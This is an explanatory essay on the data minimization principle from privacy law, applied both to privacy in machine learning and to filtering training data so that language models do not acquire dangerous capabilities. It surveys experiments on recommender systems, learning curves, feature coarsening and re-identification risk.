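# Data minimization as a way to limit unwanted capabilities in AI models

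## What data minimization is and why it might limit what a model can do

Data minimization is the rule in privacy law that an organization should collect and use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović et al., 2025), a survey of data minimization in machine learning, finds versions of the rule in the laws of the European Union, California and Brazil. The rule is meant to limit the harm when personal data leaks or when someone uses it in a way the people it describes never expected.

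AI researchers have since tried something that looks similar for a different reason. They remove selected material from the text a model learns from, hoping the model never picks up a dangerous skill. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of AI risks and safeguards, describes the approach as promising. The two practices may have little in common beyond deleting data, but if they share a logic, a rule written to protect people whose information is held in databases might also prevent surplus capabilities, meaning things a model can do that its stated purpose does not need.

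### The legal rule

The best-known wording of data minimization is in Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary in relation to the purposes" of the processing. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, examine each requirement. Relevance excludes data with no bearing on the purpose. For example, an online shop doesn't need a customer's full date of birth to recommend products, unless the recommendations are based on astrology. Necessity is stricter. If the shop could get the same result with less personal data, or with anonymous data, the larger collection probably breaks the rule. Adequacy can require more data, because a model may be inaccurate for a demographic group when the dataset contains too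 few people from it.

Each of these tests compares data with a purpose, so the rule cannot be applied until someone writes the purpose down. The preceding clause, Article 5(1)(b), requires this under the principle of purpose limitation. An organization must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later process them in a way incompatible with those purposes. For instance, a company that collects an address for billing cannot later use it for recommendations based on where the customer lives. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains that the rule therefore forbids businesses from gathering as much personal data as possible in case some of it is useful later.

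A known weakness of data minimization, which matters for AI models too, is that whoever writes the purpose also decides what data counts as surplus. European regulators have rejected "improving user experience" as too vague a purpose. But Biega and Finck think a video service would very likely pass if it wrote "provide personalized video recommendations" instead, even with the same data and system. They conclude that specifying a purpose is largely a matter of skilled legal drafting, and that the real constraint comes afterwards, from the ban on incompatible uses.

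### Fewer rows, or less in each row

An organization can minimize a dataset in more than one direction. Staab and colleagues use the example of a hospital that wants to predict which patients will develop a disease. Here is an invented version of its data:

| Patient | Age | Postcode | Smoker | Blood pressure | Developed the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 4021 | no | 118 | no |
| B | 47 | 4023 | yes | 141 | yes |
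| C | 52 | 4107 | no | 135 | no |
| D | 61 | 4021 | yes | 150 | yes |

Horizontal minimization removes rows. The hospital might train on patients A and D and never collect records for B and C. Vertical minimization keeps every patient but reduces what each row contains. The hospital might drop the postcode, or record age as "40–49" instead of 47. The columns from age to blood pressure are features, the attributes that the model takes as input, and the last column is the outcome it tries to predict. (*Only Whats Necessary* (2026), a study of video surveillance, makes a similar distinction between "depth", how much data a system uses, and "breadth", which kinds it uses.) The two operations protect people differently. If the hospital never collects records for B and C, nobody can leak them, but A and D are as exposed as before.

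Ganesh, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, go down to the level of single cells, since a fact that is redundant for one patient may be essential for another. They treat minimization as an optimization problem: keep as few cells of the table as possible, subject to

$$J(\hat\theta; X, Y) - J(\theta^*; X, Y) \le \alpha$$

Here $X$ is the full table of features and $Y$ is the column of outcomes. $\theta^*$ is the model trained on all the data, and $\hat\theta$ is the model trained only on the kept cells. $J$ is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts. $\alpha$ is the largest drop in quality that the organization will accept. How much data can be removed from a real system without exceeding that limit has to be measured.

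The formula makes "purpose" clearer by expressing it as a number. But the condition only requires the model to stay good at the intended task. It doesn't limit what else the model can learn from the dataset.

### How a model gets capabilities from data

A language model gets its abilities from training, which developers carry out in stages. The first and largest stage is pretraining. The developer takes a very large corpus, much of it from the internet, and splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model repeatedly predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to reduce the loss, a measure of prediction error. Developers then check the loss on held-out text, which the model has not trained on, to see whether it has learned anything general. According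 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this process uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

A model trained on virology papers has to learn some virology to predict their next token well, even if its developers don't intend it to. This is the intuition behind leaving such papers out of the training data.

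Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. It needs far less data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they had generated with a stronger model. A model can therefore gain a capability at either stage, and fine-tuning can introduce material that the developer kept out of the earlier training.

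Who can modify a model depends on who has access to its weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and modify it as they like. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and outsiders use it through an interface the developer controls, though some developers offer fine-tuning through that interface.

The forget domain is the subject a developer wants the model not to learn, and the retain domain is everything it should keep learning. Data filtering aims to separate the two before training, by finding and removing forget-domain material from the corpus. Unlearning aims to do so afterwards, by changing a model that has already learned the subject. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines unlearning as changing the model so that it no longer shows the unwanted knowledge or behavior, while its performance on unrelated tasks stays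 the same.

### Carrying the rule over to capabilities

Applying data minimization to capabilities begins by replacing "purpose" with a list of things the model should be able to do. CNIL, the French data protection authority, already asks for something close to this. It accepts a stated purpose for a general-purpose AI system only if the developer names both the type of system and its "technically feasible functionalities and capabilities". For example, it accepts a large language model that can answer questions and generate, translate, summarize and correct text, but not just "development of a generative AI model". As good practice, CNIL also recommends that the developer name the riskiest capabilities it can foresee and the functions it has excluded by design. CNIL asks developers to describe capabilities in order to protect the people whose data are in the corpus, and does not require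 them to keep any capability out of the model.

In privacy law, data are unnecessary if the purpose can be achieved without them, whereas in the capability version they are unnecessary if they mainly teach the model something that isn't on the list. Suppose a bank wants a customer service assistant, and the corpus contains a laboratory protocol for making a virus spread more easily. From the protocol, the model would learn a little English and scientific prose, which it could also learn from many other documents, and a fair amount of virology, which the bank's customers won't need. The developer therefore removes the protocol and similar documents and trains on the rest.

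The intended result looks like the condition above with a second half attached. Write $S$ for the part of the corpus that the developer keeps and $L$ for the loss of a model trained on it. The developer wants

$$L_{\text{retain}}(S) - L_{\text{retain}}(\text{full corpus}) \le \alpha, \quad \text{with } L_{\text{forget}}(S) \text{ as high as possible.}$$

The first half is the old requirement that the model still perform its task well. The safety argument depends on the second half, which has no counterpart in the legal rule. Minimizing the amount of data is no longer part of the goal, so a developer with this goal does not much care whether $S$ is 60% or 99.9% of the corpus.

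Simply training on less data is a poor way to limit a specific capability. Deleting half the documents at random removes about the same share of virology as of cookery and contract law. Ordinary minimization removes redundant data, which by definition hardly affect a model's performance. Minimization aimed at a capability removes data whose absence does reduce performance, but only in the forget domain. The distinction between horizontal and vertical minimization still applies loosely, since leaving out whole documents is a selective kind of horizontal minimization and deleting words or phrases inside documents is closer to the vertical kind.

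There is some reason to expect data minimization to limit what a model can do. According to the update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, early evidence suggests that filtering works better against complex harmful behavior, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple kinds, such as offensive text. A plausible explanation is that developing weapons takes many specific facts that few documents contain, while writing an insult takes almost none. But the same update reports that although researchers know larger and more diverse datasets make better models overall, they are much less sure how particular characteristics of the data give rise to particular capabilities. Using data minimization to limit specific capabilities requires understanding that link.

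### Where the analogy strains

The legal rule covers personal data, and dangerous knowledge mostly isn't personal. Staab and colleagues stress that personal data is defined broadly, as anything that someone could link, directly or indirectly, to an identifiable person, including IP addresses, cookies and online behavior. In a virology paper, that includes the authors' names and perhaps an email address, but not the genetic sequence or the method for growing the virus. A developer could pass a strict privacy review by removing the names from every virology paper in a corpus, without removing any of the dangerous knowledge. The rule doesn't require developers to remove that knowledge, and whether other legal duties do is a separate dispute.

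A more basic mismatch is that privacy protects the individual behind a record, while a capability depends on what a model learns from many records together. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that some developers build into training, limits how much any single training example can affect the result. A hospital model with a strong guarantee of this kind comes out nearly the same whether or not a particular patient's record is included, and it can still learn that smokers with high blood pressure fall ill more often. This suits the hospital, which wants to learn general patterns without exposing individual patients. But a dangerous capability comes from such general patterns, so a training method could give excellent privacy to the author of every virology paper and still produce a model that is competent in virology.

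Barez and colleagues draw the same distinction for unlearning, ranking removal tasks by difficulty. Undoing the effect of specific data points is relatively straightforward, so they consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning. General knowledge that is spread over many documents is harder to remove. The hardest targets are knowledge that is harmful only in some contexts and abilities that emerge when a model combines several harmless ones, as when it builds a security exploit out of basic programming concepts. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) attributes the safety problem to "latent information", since a user can assemble many dangerous things from training data that are innocuous or have legitimate uses. Both works are about unlearning, but the objection applies at least as strongly to filtering, because a filter that inspects documents one at a time won't remove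 any of them if each is harmless.

Even if a model could in principle derive a protocol from textbook biology, it might not do so, or might get the steps wrong. A model that has to work everything out is presumably worse at the task than one that was trained on the protocol. How much worse needs to be measured, and probably depends on how well the model reasons.

It is easier to judge which data are necessary for a system with one purpose than for a general-purpose model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that developers' training corpora are larger than any single purpose requires and serve purposes that nobody had specified when the data were collected. Regulators have adapted the necessity test without making it much narrower. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), guidance from the board of European data protection authorities,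 directs those authorities to consider whether the amount of personal data is proportionate and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) confirms that minimization does not prohibit training on very large volumes of data, as long as the developer considers beforehand which personal data are useful and collects only those.

Under the capability version of data minimization, the virology paper is relevant and arguably necessary for a model whose stated purpose is to answer questions, because somebody will ask about viruses. Nearly all data is useful for a system that should do nearly everything, so the drafting problem that Biega and Finck describe recurs in a worse form.

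Safety filtering avoids this problem by keeping data by default. The developer names a forget domain and removes only the documents that fall inside it. Privacy law has the opposite default, which is to exclude data unless there is a reason to use it. Filtering is therefore minimization only in a loose sense. The developer still judges whether material serves anything the model is meant to do, but makes that judgment about far fewer documents.

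Judging even that smaller set of data can be hard because much of it is dual-use, with both beneficial and harmful applications. The update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* gives the example of coding skill, which is valuable to legitimate users but also helps in cyberattacks. Barez and colleagues add that a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities may fail to recognize and avoid them in new settings. In the terms of Article 5(1)(c), some of the data that a cautious developer would like to delete may be needed for the dataset to be adequate.

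### What experiments have to settle

So the analogy supplies a hypothesis, and three things decide whether it is any good.

One question is whether limiting the training data removes the capability. Poor predictions on virology text are only partial evidence that it does. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that cannot reproduce specific content may still reconstruct the underlying ability by other means, so a useful test has to measure what the model can do with the subject as well as what it can reproduce.

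Data minimization may also remove knowledge that the model should keep. Tests for this loss should focus on the parts of the retain domain that border on the forget domain, because an average over all subjects could hide it. For example, a model trained without dangerous virology might still write good poetry and code but give noticeably worse answers about vaccines.

The last question is whether the capability stays absent when someone tries to train it back in. The developer of a closed model can at least refuse to fine-tune it on certain material. An open-weight developer has no such control and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, cannot recall the model after release. Any limit achieved by leaving out data therefore has to withstand fine-tuning by anyone who has the weights, a set of virology papers and some computing time.

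## Training on fewer records: how much accuracy is lost

Several experiments test data minimization by giving recommender systems fewer records. These systems suggest films or shops based on what a person rated or bought before. Researchers can easily simulate minimization by hiding part of a public dataset of ratings and measuring how much worse the predictions get. Each rating counts as one record.

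### Shorter histories

In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) used about 2,500 users from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. Each user had at least 45 ratings. The researchers kept the full histories of a random 70% of the users. For the remaining users, they set aside 30% of the ratings as a test and gave the system only a few of the rest. They tried two standard algorithms. Nearest neighbors predicts a rating from those of 30 similar users. Matrix factorization describes each user and each film by 30 learned numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two sets match.

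The table shows the results when the researchers randomly chose which ratings to keep. The error is the root mean squared error, which is roughly how many stars a prediction is off by, on a scale from 0.5 to 5.

| Ratings kept per user | Share withheld | Error, nearest neighbors | Error, matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.051 | 0.861 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
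| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| up to 100 | 6% | 0.915 | 0.818 |
| all | 0% | 0.915 | 0.818 |

With matrix factorization, hiding 90% of a person's ratings raises the error by 0.025 stars, or about 3%. The error rises by about 11% with nearest neighbors, because that method uses the remaining ratings to find similar users.

These results make minimization look less harmful to accuracy than it is. The system still had the complete histories of 70% of the users, so it had nearly as much information about the films as before. When the researchers removed the parts of the matrix factorization model that represent average ratings, minimization reduced accuracy more, which suggests that much of the accuracy came from those averages. Ratings also vary little (61% are 3, 3.5 or 4 stars), so a guess near the average is rarely far off. The experiment mainly shows that a service can do without most of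 one person's data if it has everyone else's.

Accuracy also depends on which ratings are kept. When matrix factorization was given only ratings of a user's favorite films, its error rose from 0.886 with one rating to 0.999 with fifteen. Biega and colleagues suspect that each extra favorite further skewed the model's representation of the user.

In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) looked for the smallest history per user that preserves a given share of ranking quality. Their best method for strict targets starts from the full history and repeatedly drops the item whose removal lowers quality least, stopping when any further removal would miss the target. On Netflix data, the stronger of their two recommendation algorithms needed 49% of the records to retain 98% of its quality, but 98.5% to retain all of it.

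With a 99% target, careful selection could drop 54% of the records of the Netflix users with the longest histories, while random selection could drop only about 5%. But the method needed the full history to start from, so it doesn't help a company that wants to avoid collecting the data at all. It also took about 60,000 runs of the model per user. Leysen and colleagues shortened only the history that an already trained model uses, and did not reduce its training data.

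### The learning curve

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of records it trained on. In many systems the error falls roughly as a power of that number:

$$E(n) = c + a\,n^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of records and $c$ is the error that remains no matter how much data the model gets. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the task and the algorithm, and a larger $b$ means faster learning.

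For the hospital in the previous section, we can use the invented constants $c = 0.08$, $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$. A model trained on 1,000 patient records would then get 14.3% of its predictions wrong, compared with 10.0% for 10,000 records and 8.6% for 100,000. The first 9,000 extra records would improve accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, and the next 90,000 by only 1.4.

Now suppose the hospital wants to stop collecting when another thousand records would improve accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The slope of the curve is

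$$E'(n) = -ab\,n^{-b-1} = -n^{-1.5}$$

because $ab = 1$. Another thousand records therefore reduce the error by about $1000\,n^{-1.5}$. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives $n^{1.5} = 10^6$, so the hospital should stop at about 10,000 records. (Subtracting exact values of $E$ instead of using the slope puts the point slightly earlier, near 9,500.)

The stopping point depends heavily on the threshold. If the hospital collects records until another thousand would add less than 0.01 points of accuracy, it stops at about 46,000. The small gains it gives up also add up. A hospital that stops at 10,000 records when it could have had 100,000 makes one extra wrong prediction for about every seventy patients. Whether that is acceptable is a medical and legal judgment.

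PANELFIT's *Data minimization*, guidance on applying EU data protection law to AI, advises organizations to start with a limited amount of training data, monitor accuracy as they add to it, and collect more only if it seems necessary.

### A rule for when to stop collecting

The hospital in the example knew its constants. A real organization has to estimate them from the data it has collected so far, and Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, built a procedure for doing so. They call it FIDO, and it repeats three steps:

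1. Collect a small batch of records.
2. Train the model on subsets of different sizes from everything collected so far, measure the error of each version on held-out data, and fit a curve to the results.
3. Stop if the slope of the curve shows that the return on another record has fallen below a chosen threshold. Otherwise collect another batch.

The fitted curve consists of three power laws joined end to end, one for each phase that Joel Hestness and colleagues described in 2017. In the first phase, the model has too little data to predict well. In the second, which is long, accuracy improves steadily with more data. In the third, the curve flattens. Shanmugam and colleagues argue that an organization in the flat phase would find it hard to justify further collection as "necessary" under the GDPR.

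The tests of FIDO used MovieLens and Google ratings of local businesses. In one test on the Google data, with 1,500 users and batches of 2%, an observer who could see the whole learning curve would have stopped after collecting 42% of the data. FIDO stopped at 41%. A single power law, the usual choice, stopped at 62%, because a curve fitted to the steep middle phase predicts gains in the flat phase that don't occur. A variant with an extra exponential term stopped too early, at 25%.

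The rule treats the choice of model as fixed, and Shanmugam and colleagues acknowledge that a company acting in bad faith could pick one that needs a lot of personal data. Even an honest company faces a version of this problem, because better models can need more data to maintain their quality. In the experiments by Leysen and colleagues, the weaker algorithm needed much less data to retain 98% of its own quality. Arabzadeh (2025), in *Optimal Dataset Size for Recommender Systems*, similarly found that algorithms with lower scores were less sensitive to cuts in training data. This may be because better models make better use of the additional records.

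### When the curve misleads

FIDO assumes that more data never makes the model worse. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) checked this kind of assumption for more than twenty algorithms on 72 classification datasets. About 14% of the learning curves broke the expected pattern, in which error falls steadily as data is added, but by less each time. In some curves, error rose to a peak before falling again. In others, it rose and never recovered, or dropped suddenly after a flat stretch. When error rose at some point, a power law fitted the curve far less well, with a typical squared error more than ten times as large.

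A sudden drop in error is the most difficult case for a stopping rule, since the organization may stop adding data just before it starts to help. How often irregular curves occur depends on the algorithm. Yan and colleagues found them in 1.5% of cases for decision trees but 28% for a simple neural network, although standardizing the input features largely fixed the problem for the network.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems* (Abdou, 2026) also provides newer evidence against the flat phase itself. Abdou trained ten combinations of software and algorithm on samples of 100,000 to 100 million records from 11 large datasets. Ranking quality usually kept rising as the samples grew, and in about three quarters of the series the largest sample gave the best result. Abdou rescaled every series to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, which hides the absolute size of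 the late gains. Still, the median slope near the end was close to 1 on that scale, about that of a straight line, whereas a curve like the hospital's would be much flatter by then.

Abdou's test design may explain part of this. Abdou fed each reduced sample into software that handled both training and scoring, so the test data probably shrank along with the training data. Such choices can change the results greatly. In Arabzadeh's tests of 12 algorithms on seven datasets, training on half the data lowered ranking quality by about 36% on average under one design and raised it by as much as 10% in some cases under another. The measures also differed, since Shanmugam and colleagues measured errors in predicted ratings and Abdou measured the order of the top ten recommendations. These measures need not level off at the same amount of data. So it remains unclear how much data a large recommender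 system could give up without losing accuracy.

### Losses that the average hides

Biega and colleagues found that the spread of errors across users looked almost the same before and after minimization. But the errors for individual users had changed, and some users had lost a lot of accuracy. A rule that protects average accuracy therefore permits much more deletion than one that protects every user's accuracy.

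It is hard to predict who will lose accuracy. Biega and colleagues tried to predict each person's loss from six characteristics, including the length of the history and the popularity of the films in it. For nearest neighbors, these explained at most about 10% of the variation. Losses varied more among people with short histories and among people whose tastes resembled few others'. The researchers consider it plausible that minorities would lose the most, because a system can serve the majority from a few ratings each by using data from many similar users, but they did not test this on demographic groups.

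Shanmugam and colleagues found that predictions got worse for about 20% of users as the system collected more data. Part of this is noise, since each person has few ratings to test on, but the additional data may also have been unrepresentative of that person. They also tried collecting the ratings that the system predicted with the least certainty. This method reached the stopping point with less data overall but took a large share of it from a small number of people, so they recommend collecting at random.

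### How much a random cut weakens a capability

Suppose a developer trains a language model on a random fraction $f$ of the corpus to make it worse at virology. If the simple power law holds for each subject separately, the part of the error that more data could remove is multiplied by $f^{-b}$. With $b = 0.5$, doubling that part of the error in virology requires discarding three quarters of the corpus, which also doubles it in every other subject with the same curve. With a flatter curve, say $b = 0.1$, the same doubling requires discarding 99.9% of the corpus.

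The curve differs between subjects. A subject with few documents may still be in the steep early phase, where a random cut could hurt it much more than a common subject. Such a cut might therefore remove dangerous knowledge of virology if that knowledge is rare, but the developer would also lose other rare knowledge, such as that of rare diseases and small languages. Subjects also overlap, so a model trained on few virology papers can still learn from the rest of biology, much as the film system made decent predictions for someone with a single rating.

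Removing records at random could make a model learn a dangerous protocol better if that protocol remains in the dataset. Staab and colleagues point out that if a developer trains on a smaller dataset with the same computing budget, the model sees each remaining example more often and is more likely to memorize it.

Selective deletion can have a much sharper effect. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) examined methods for discarding uninformative training images. One method discards the images for which the model's predictions fluctuate least during training. On a dataset with 100 categories of image, it gave arguably the best average accuracy of the methods compared. But the average accuracy did not reveal an unintended side effect: by the time the method had cut the dataset to a tenth of its size, it had deleted some categories entirely, mostly ones the model already classified poorly.

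## Using fewer or coarser features: accuracy, and what can still be inferred

To limit what a model can infer about the people in a dataset, an organization needs vertical minimization, which removes features or makes them less precise. A model can predict disease without recognizing individual patients or inferring their religion, so both abilities are surplus capabilities. Researchers can measure them fairly easily by training a second model to do those tasks and testing how well it does.

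In principle, removing features puts a hard ceiling on such guesses. Let $X'$ be the features that remain, $A$ a sensitive attribute such as religion, and $g(X')$ anything a model computes from those features. For a person outside the training data,

$$I(A; g(X')) \le I(A; X')$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This holds for any model, however large. If the remaining features carry no information about religion, no amount of training will let the model guess it better than someone who only knows how common each religion is. But the remaining features usually do carry some.

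### How a deleted column survives

Suppose the hospital deletes the column that records whether a patient smokes. We can invent some numbers: 20% of patients smoke, 60% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers have high blood pressure, and 40% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers live in postcode 4021. Suppose also that blood pressure and postcode are unrelated within each of the two groups. For a patient with high blood pressure in postcode 4021, the odds of being a smoker are

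$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.6}{0.3} \times \frac{0.4}{0.1} = 0.25 \times 2 \times 4 = 2$$

or two to one. Anyone who knows these rates can therefore give the patient a 67% chance of being a smoker, although the table no longer mentions smoking. Blood pressure and postcode are acting as proxies, features that partly reveal another attribute. Blood pressure alone would raise the estimate from 20% to 33%, and postcode alone to 50%.

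The hospital could shorten the postcode to its first two digits. If 50% of smokers and 40% of non-smokers live in the larger area, the last factor falls from 4 to 1.25 and the estimate from 67% to 38%. The hospital can't do much about blood pressure, because it needs that feature to predict the disease.

This is why Staab and colleagues, in their survey, call the number of features a naive measure of privacy risk. The risk depends on how much the remaining features reveal together.

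### Searching for the smallest table

The accuracy condition from Ganesh and colleagues in the first section is one part of a two-level optimization problem. In full, it is

$$\min_{B \in \{\bot,1\}^{n \times p}} \|B\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\hat\theta; X, Y) - J(\theta^*; X, Y) \le \alpha$$

$$\text{where} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i \odot B_i),\, y_i\big)$$

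The table has $n$ people and $p$ features. The matrix $B$ has the same shape, with a 1 for each cell to keep and a $\bot$ for each cell to blank out, and $\|B\|_1$ is the number of cells kept. In the second line, $x_i \odot B_i$ is what remains of person $i$'s record, $f_\theta$ is the model's prediction from it, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. This line describes training a model on the reduced table. The first line describes finding the smallest table whose model stays within the tolerated loss $\alpha$ when tested on the complete data.

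Nobody can solve this exactly for a table of realistic size. Even the hospital's four patients and four features allow $2^{16}$, or 65,536, reduced tables, and each one requires training a model. Ganesh and colleagues therefore fixed the number of cells to keep and looked for a good selection of that size, using three approximate methods:

- One method uses calculus to estimate how much the loss would change if a cell were blank, and keeps the cells that matter most. It is fast for simple models, but the estimate gets less reliable as more cells go.
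- Another trains models on many randomly thinned tables and scores each cell by comparing the average loss with and without it. It treats cells as independent, which fails when features are strongly correlated.
- An evolutionary algorithm starts from random selections, changes a few cells in each, combines pairs of selections, and keeps the ones that produce the best models. It needs by far the most training runs.

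They compared these with dropping whole features, whole rows or random cells. On data about 11,162 customers from a bank's telemarketing campaign, the evolutionary algorithm kept only 18.75% of the cells for a 2% drop in accuracy, and 6.25% for a 5% drop. In slides about the work, Ganesh and colleagues give a more modest general result, that up to 60–70% of the data can be removed "in many cases" for a drop of less than 1–2%. Some of this redundancy is trivial. For example, the pixels around the edge of their handwritten digit images are always blank.

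The selections also differed greatly from run to run. When the researchers ran the evolutionary algorithm five times on the bank data, keeping a quarter of the cells each time, no two results overlapped by more than 25.51%. Two random selections of that size would share about a quarter of their cells, so this overlap may be little better than chance. Hardly any particular cell was needed, even though some selection of roughly that size was, which complicates applying a legal rule that depends on whether a given piece of data is necessary.

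### Less data without less inference

A cell can be redundant because it is irrelevant to the task or because other cells predict it. Deleting a cell that others predict reduces accuracy only slightly, but it also hides little, since an attacker can predict it too. To train on a table with gaps, Ganesh and colleagues filled each gap with its expected value given the rest of the record, using averages and correlations from separate public data. Their simulated attacker used the same method to recover the deleted values.

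This reconstruction attack still recovered a significant amount of information from the smallest tables. Another test measured re-identification, in which an attacker who holds someone's complete record tries to find the matching row in the reduced table. The score is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct row, so 1 means the attacker always ranks it first. With the digit images, the score stayed close to 1 under most methods even when only about 20% of the data was left.

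A test that assumes the attacker already has the complete record is demanding, but partial knowledge can be enough to identify someone. The slides by Ganesh and colleagues give the example of a table listing people's postcode, age, gender and whether they carry a genetic marker for cancer. Even with the names deleted, the table shows that a 27-year-old woman in a certain postcode has the marker, and an attacker can find her name in a public voter database.

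Re-identification and reconstruction risks can also differ within the same dataset. The digit images vary a lot, so each one is easy to match, but its missing pixels are comparatively hard to fill in. The bank records were harder to match, but their missing values were easier to fill in. The calculus-based method was among the better methods for limiting re-identification in the bank data, but it left higher reconstruction risks in both datasets. Dropping whole features preserved accuracy reasonably well but failed to prevent re-identification, because a few distinctive columns can be enough to identify someone.

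Ganesh and colleagues also tried membership inference, where the attacker sees only the trained model and tries to tell whether a particular person was in its training data. With some of the methods, this risk fell as the dataset shrank, though not in proportion.

The researchers made privacy part of the goal by penalizing each feature based on how many distinct values it has. This made the method more likely to delete features like phone numbers. On the digit images, it cut the re-identification risk by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. It did not bring a similar improvement on census data about employment, which the researchers attribute to insufficient tuning. A method designed only to shrink a table may do little to reduce what the table reveals.

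### Ranges instead of exact values

An organization can often keep a feature but record it less precisely. *From Principle to Practice* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2023) mentions a Dutch tax agency that collected applicants' citizenship to detect fraud in childcare benefits. Knowing only whether someone was a resident would have worked equally well, and the agency was fined €2.75 million.

In *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models*, Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020) use a trained model to decide how precise its inputs need to be. They fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, to imitate the model's predictions. If the model treats everyone aged 40 to 49 alike, a new customer only has to state that range. The researchers report "little to no impact" on accuracy. But the original model still needs exact data for training, so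 the method benefits only people who supply data later.

Staab and colleagues object that this approach measures privacy by how much detail a set of ranges removes, regardless of what an attacker can learn. Suppose a medical attribute has four possible values, and patients with either of the first two need medication. Two ways of merging the values get the same score, but merging the first with the second and the third with the fourth reveals exactly who needs medication, while merging the first with the fourth and the second with the third hides it.

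Their own method also builds a decision tree, but chooses each question by two criteria. It looks for groups of people that have the same outcome but differ in their personal attributes. Each split minimizes

$$(1-\lambda)\cdot 2G_y + \lambda\Big(1 - \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\sigma_p G_p\Big)$$

$G$ measures how mixed a group is and equals 0 when everyone in it has the same value. $G_y$ is this measure for the outcome, $G_p$ is the measure for personal attribute $p$, and $P$ is the set of all such attributes. $\sigma_p$ rescales the scores so that attributes with many values do not dominate. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on privacy. The finished tree supplies the ranges for each feature.

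One test of this method used US census records to predict whether people have a job. The records had 16 attributes with 196 possible values in total. The method reduced these values to 34, for instance by putting everyone aged 20 to 63 into one range. The error rate of the predictions rose by only 0.01. Ten of the attributes, including race and ancestry, were unnecessary, so nobody would have to collect them.

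An attacker who tried to recover the original values from the ranges got 23% of them wrong on average. Guessing the most common value for every attribute would get 27.5% wrong, so the ranges improved the attacker's accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points. For sex, the attacker's error was 48%, almost as bad as tossing a coin.

The method also needs little exact data. In a test on the same census task, ranges learned from 3% of the data worked almost as well as ranges learned from a much larger share. The organization could therefore collect exact data from a small group and only ranges from everyone else, for example with tick boxes on a form. The methods of Ganesh and colleagues, by contrast, choose cells from data already collected.

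Some people are less protected than the average suggests. Staab and colleagues found a much lower error rate among the guesses an attacker was most confident about. In a version of 223,531 census records with 33 ranges and categories in total, 44 people still had a unique combination. Two leaks that use different ranges can also reveal more than either does alone. For example, someone listed as 40–49 in one dataset and 45–54 in another must be between 45 and 49.

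### Sensors and cameras

With data from sensors, it is less clear which features are personal. A count of data packets says nothing obvious about anybody, but it may be typical of one household. Shaowang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Data Minimization for Machine Learning over Internet-of-Things Data Streams*, make identification itself the thing to minimize. From the full set of features $F$, they look for the subset $S$ that solves

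$$\min_{S \subseteq F} \text{Identifiability}(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Accuracy}(S) \ge (1-l)\,\text{Accuracy}(F)$$

Identifiability is the accuracy of a second model trained to name the user from the same features, and $l$ is the tolerated loss, here 1%. Trying every subset takes too long with more than about 15 features, so the researchers first used a quick ranking to cut large feature sets to 10–15, then tried every combination of those.

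| Task | Accuracy before → after | Identifiability before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize a device (summary statistics) | 95.6% → 94.8% | 69.5% → 52.8% |
| Recognize a device (IoT Sentinel data) | 70.6% → 70.0% | 62.0% → 50.9% |
| Detect an attack (CIC-IDS data) | 98.0% → 97.0% | 57.7% → 45.9% |
| Detect an attack (IoT-23 data) | 99.9% → 99.1% | 78.0% → 69.8% |
| Recognize a person's movements | 87.8% → 81.7% | 99.9% → 66.5% |
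| Recognize a device (raw packet data) | 98.1% → 92.5% | 86.4% → 57.0% |
| Recognize an online service | 95.5% → 85.0% | 91.6% → 77.8% |

The best result within the 1% tolerance is in the first row, where identifiability fell by 16.7 points. Most of that drop came from cutting the 36 features to the best four, which lowered identifiability to 56.4% and left accuracy unchanged.

The last three rows far exceed the tolerance because the researchers applied it only after the quick ranking had discarded most of the features. All three datasets have more than a hundred features, and two have thousands that each record a single bit of a data packet. When information is spread across so many features, a handful of them can't keep the results within the tolerance.

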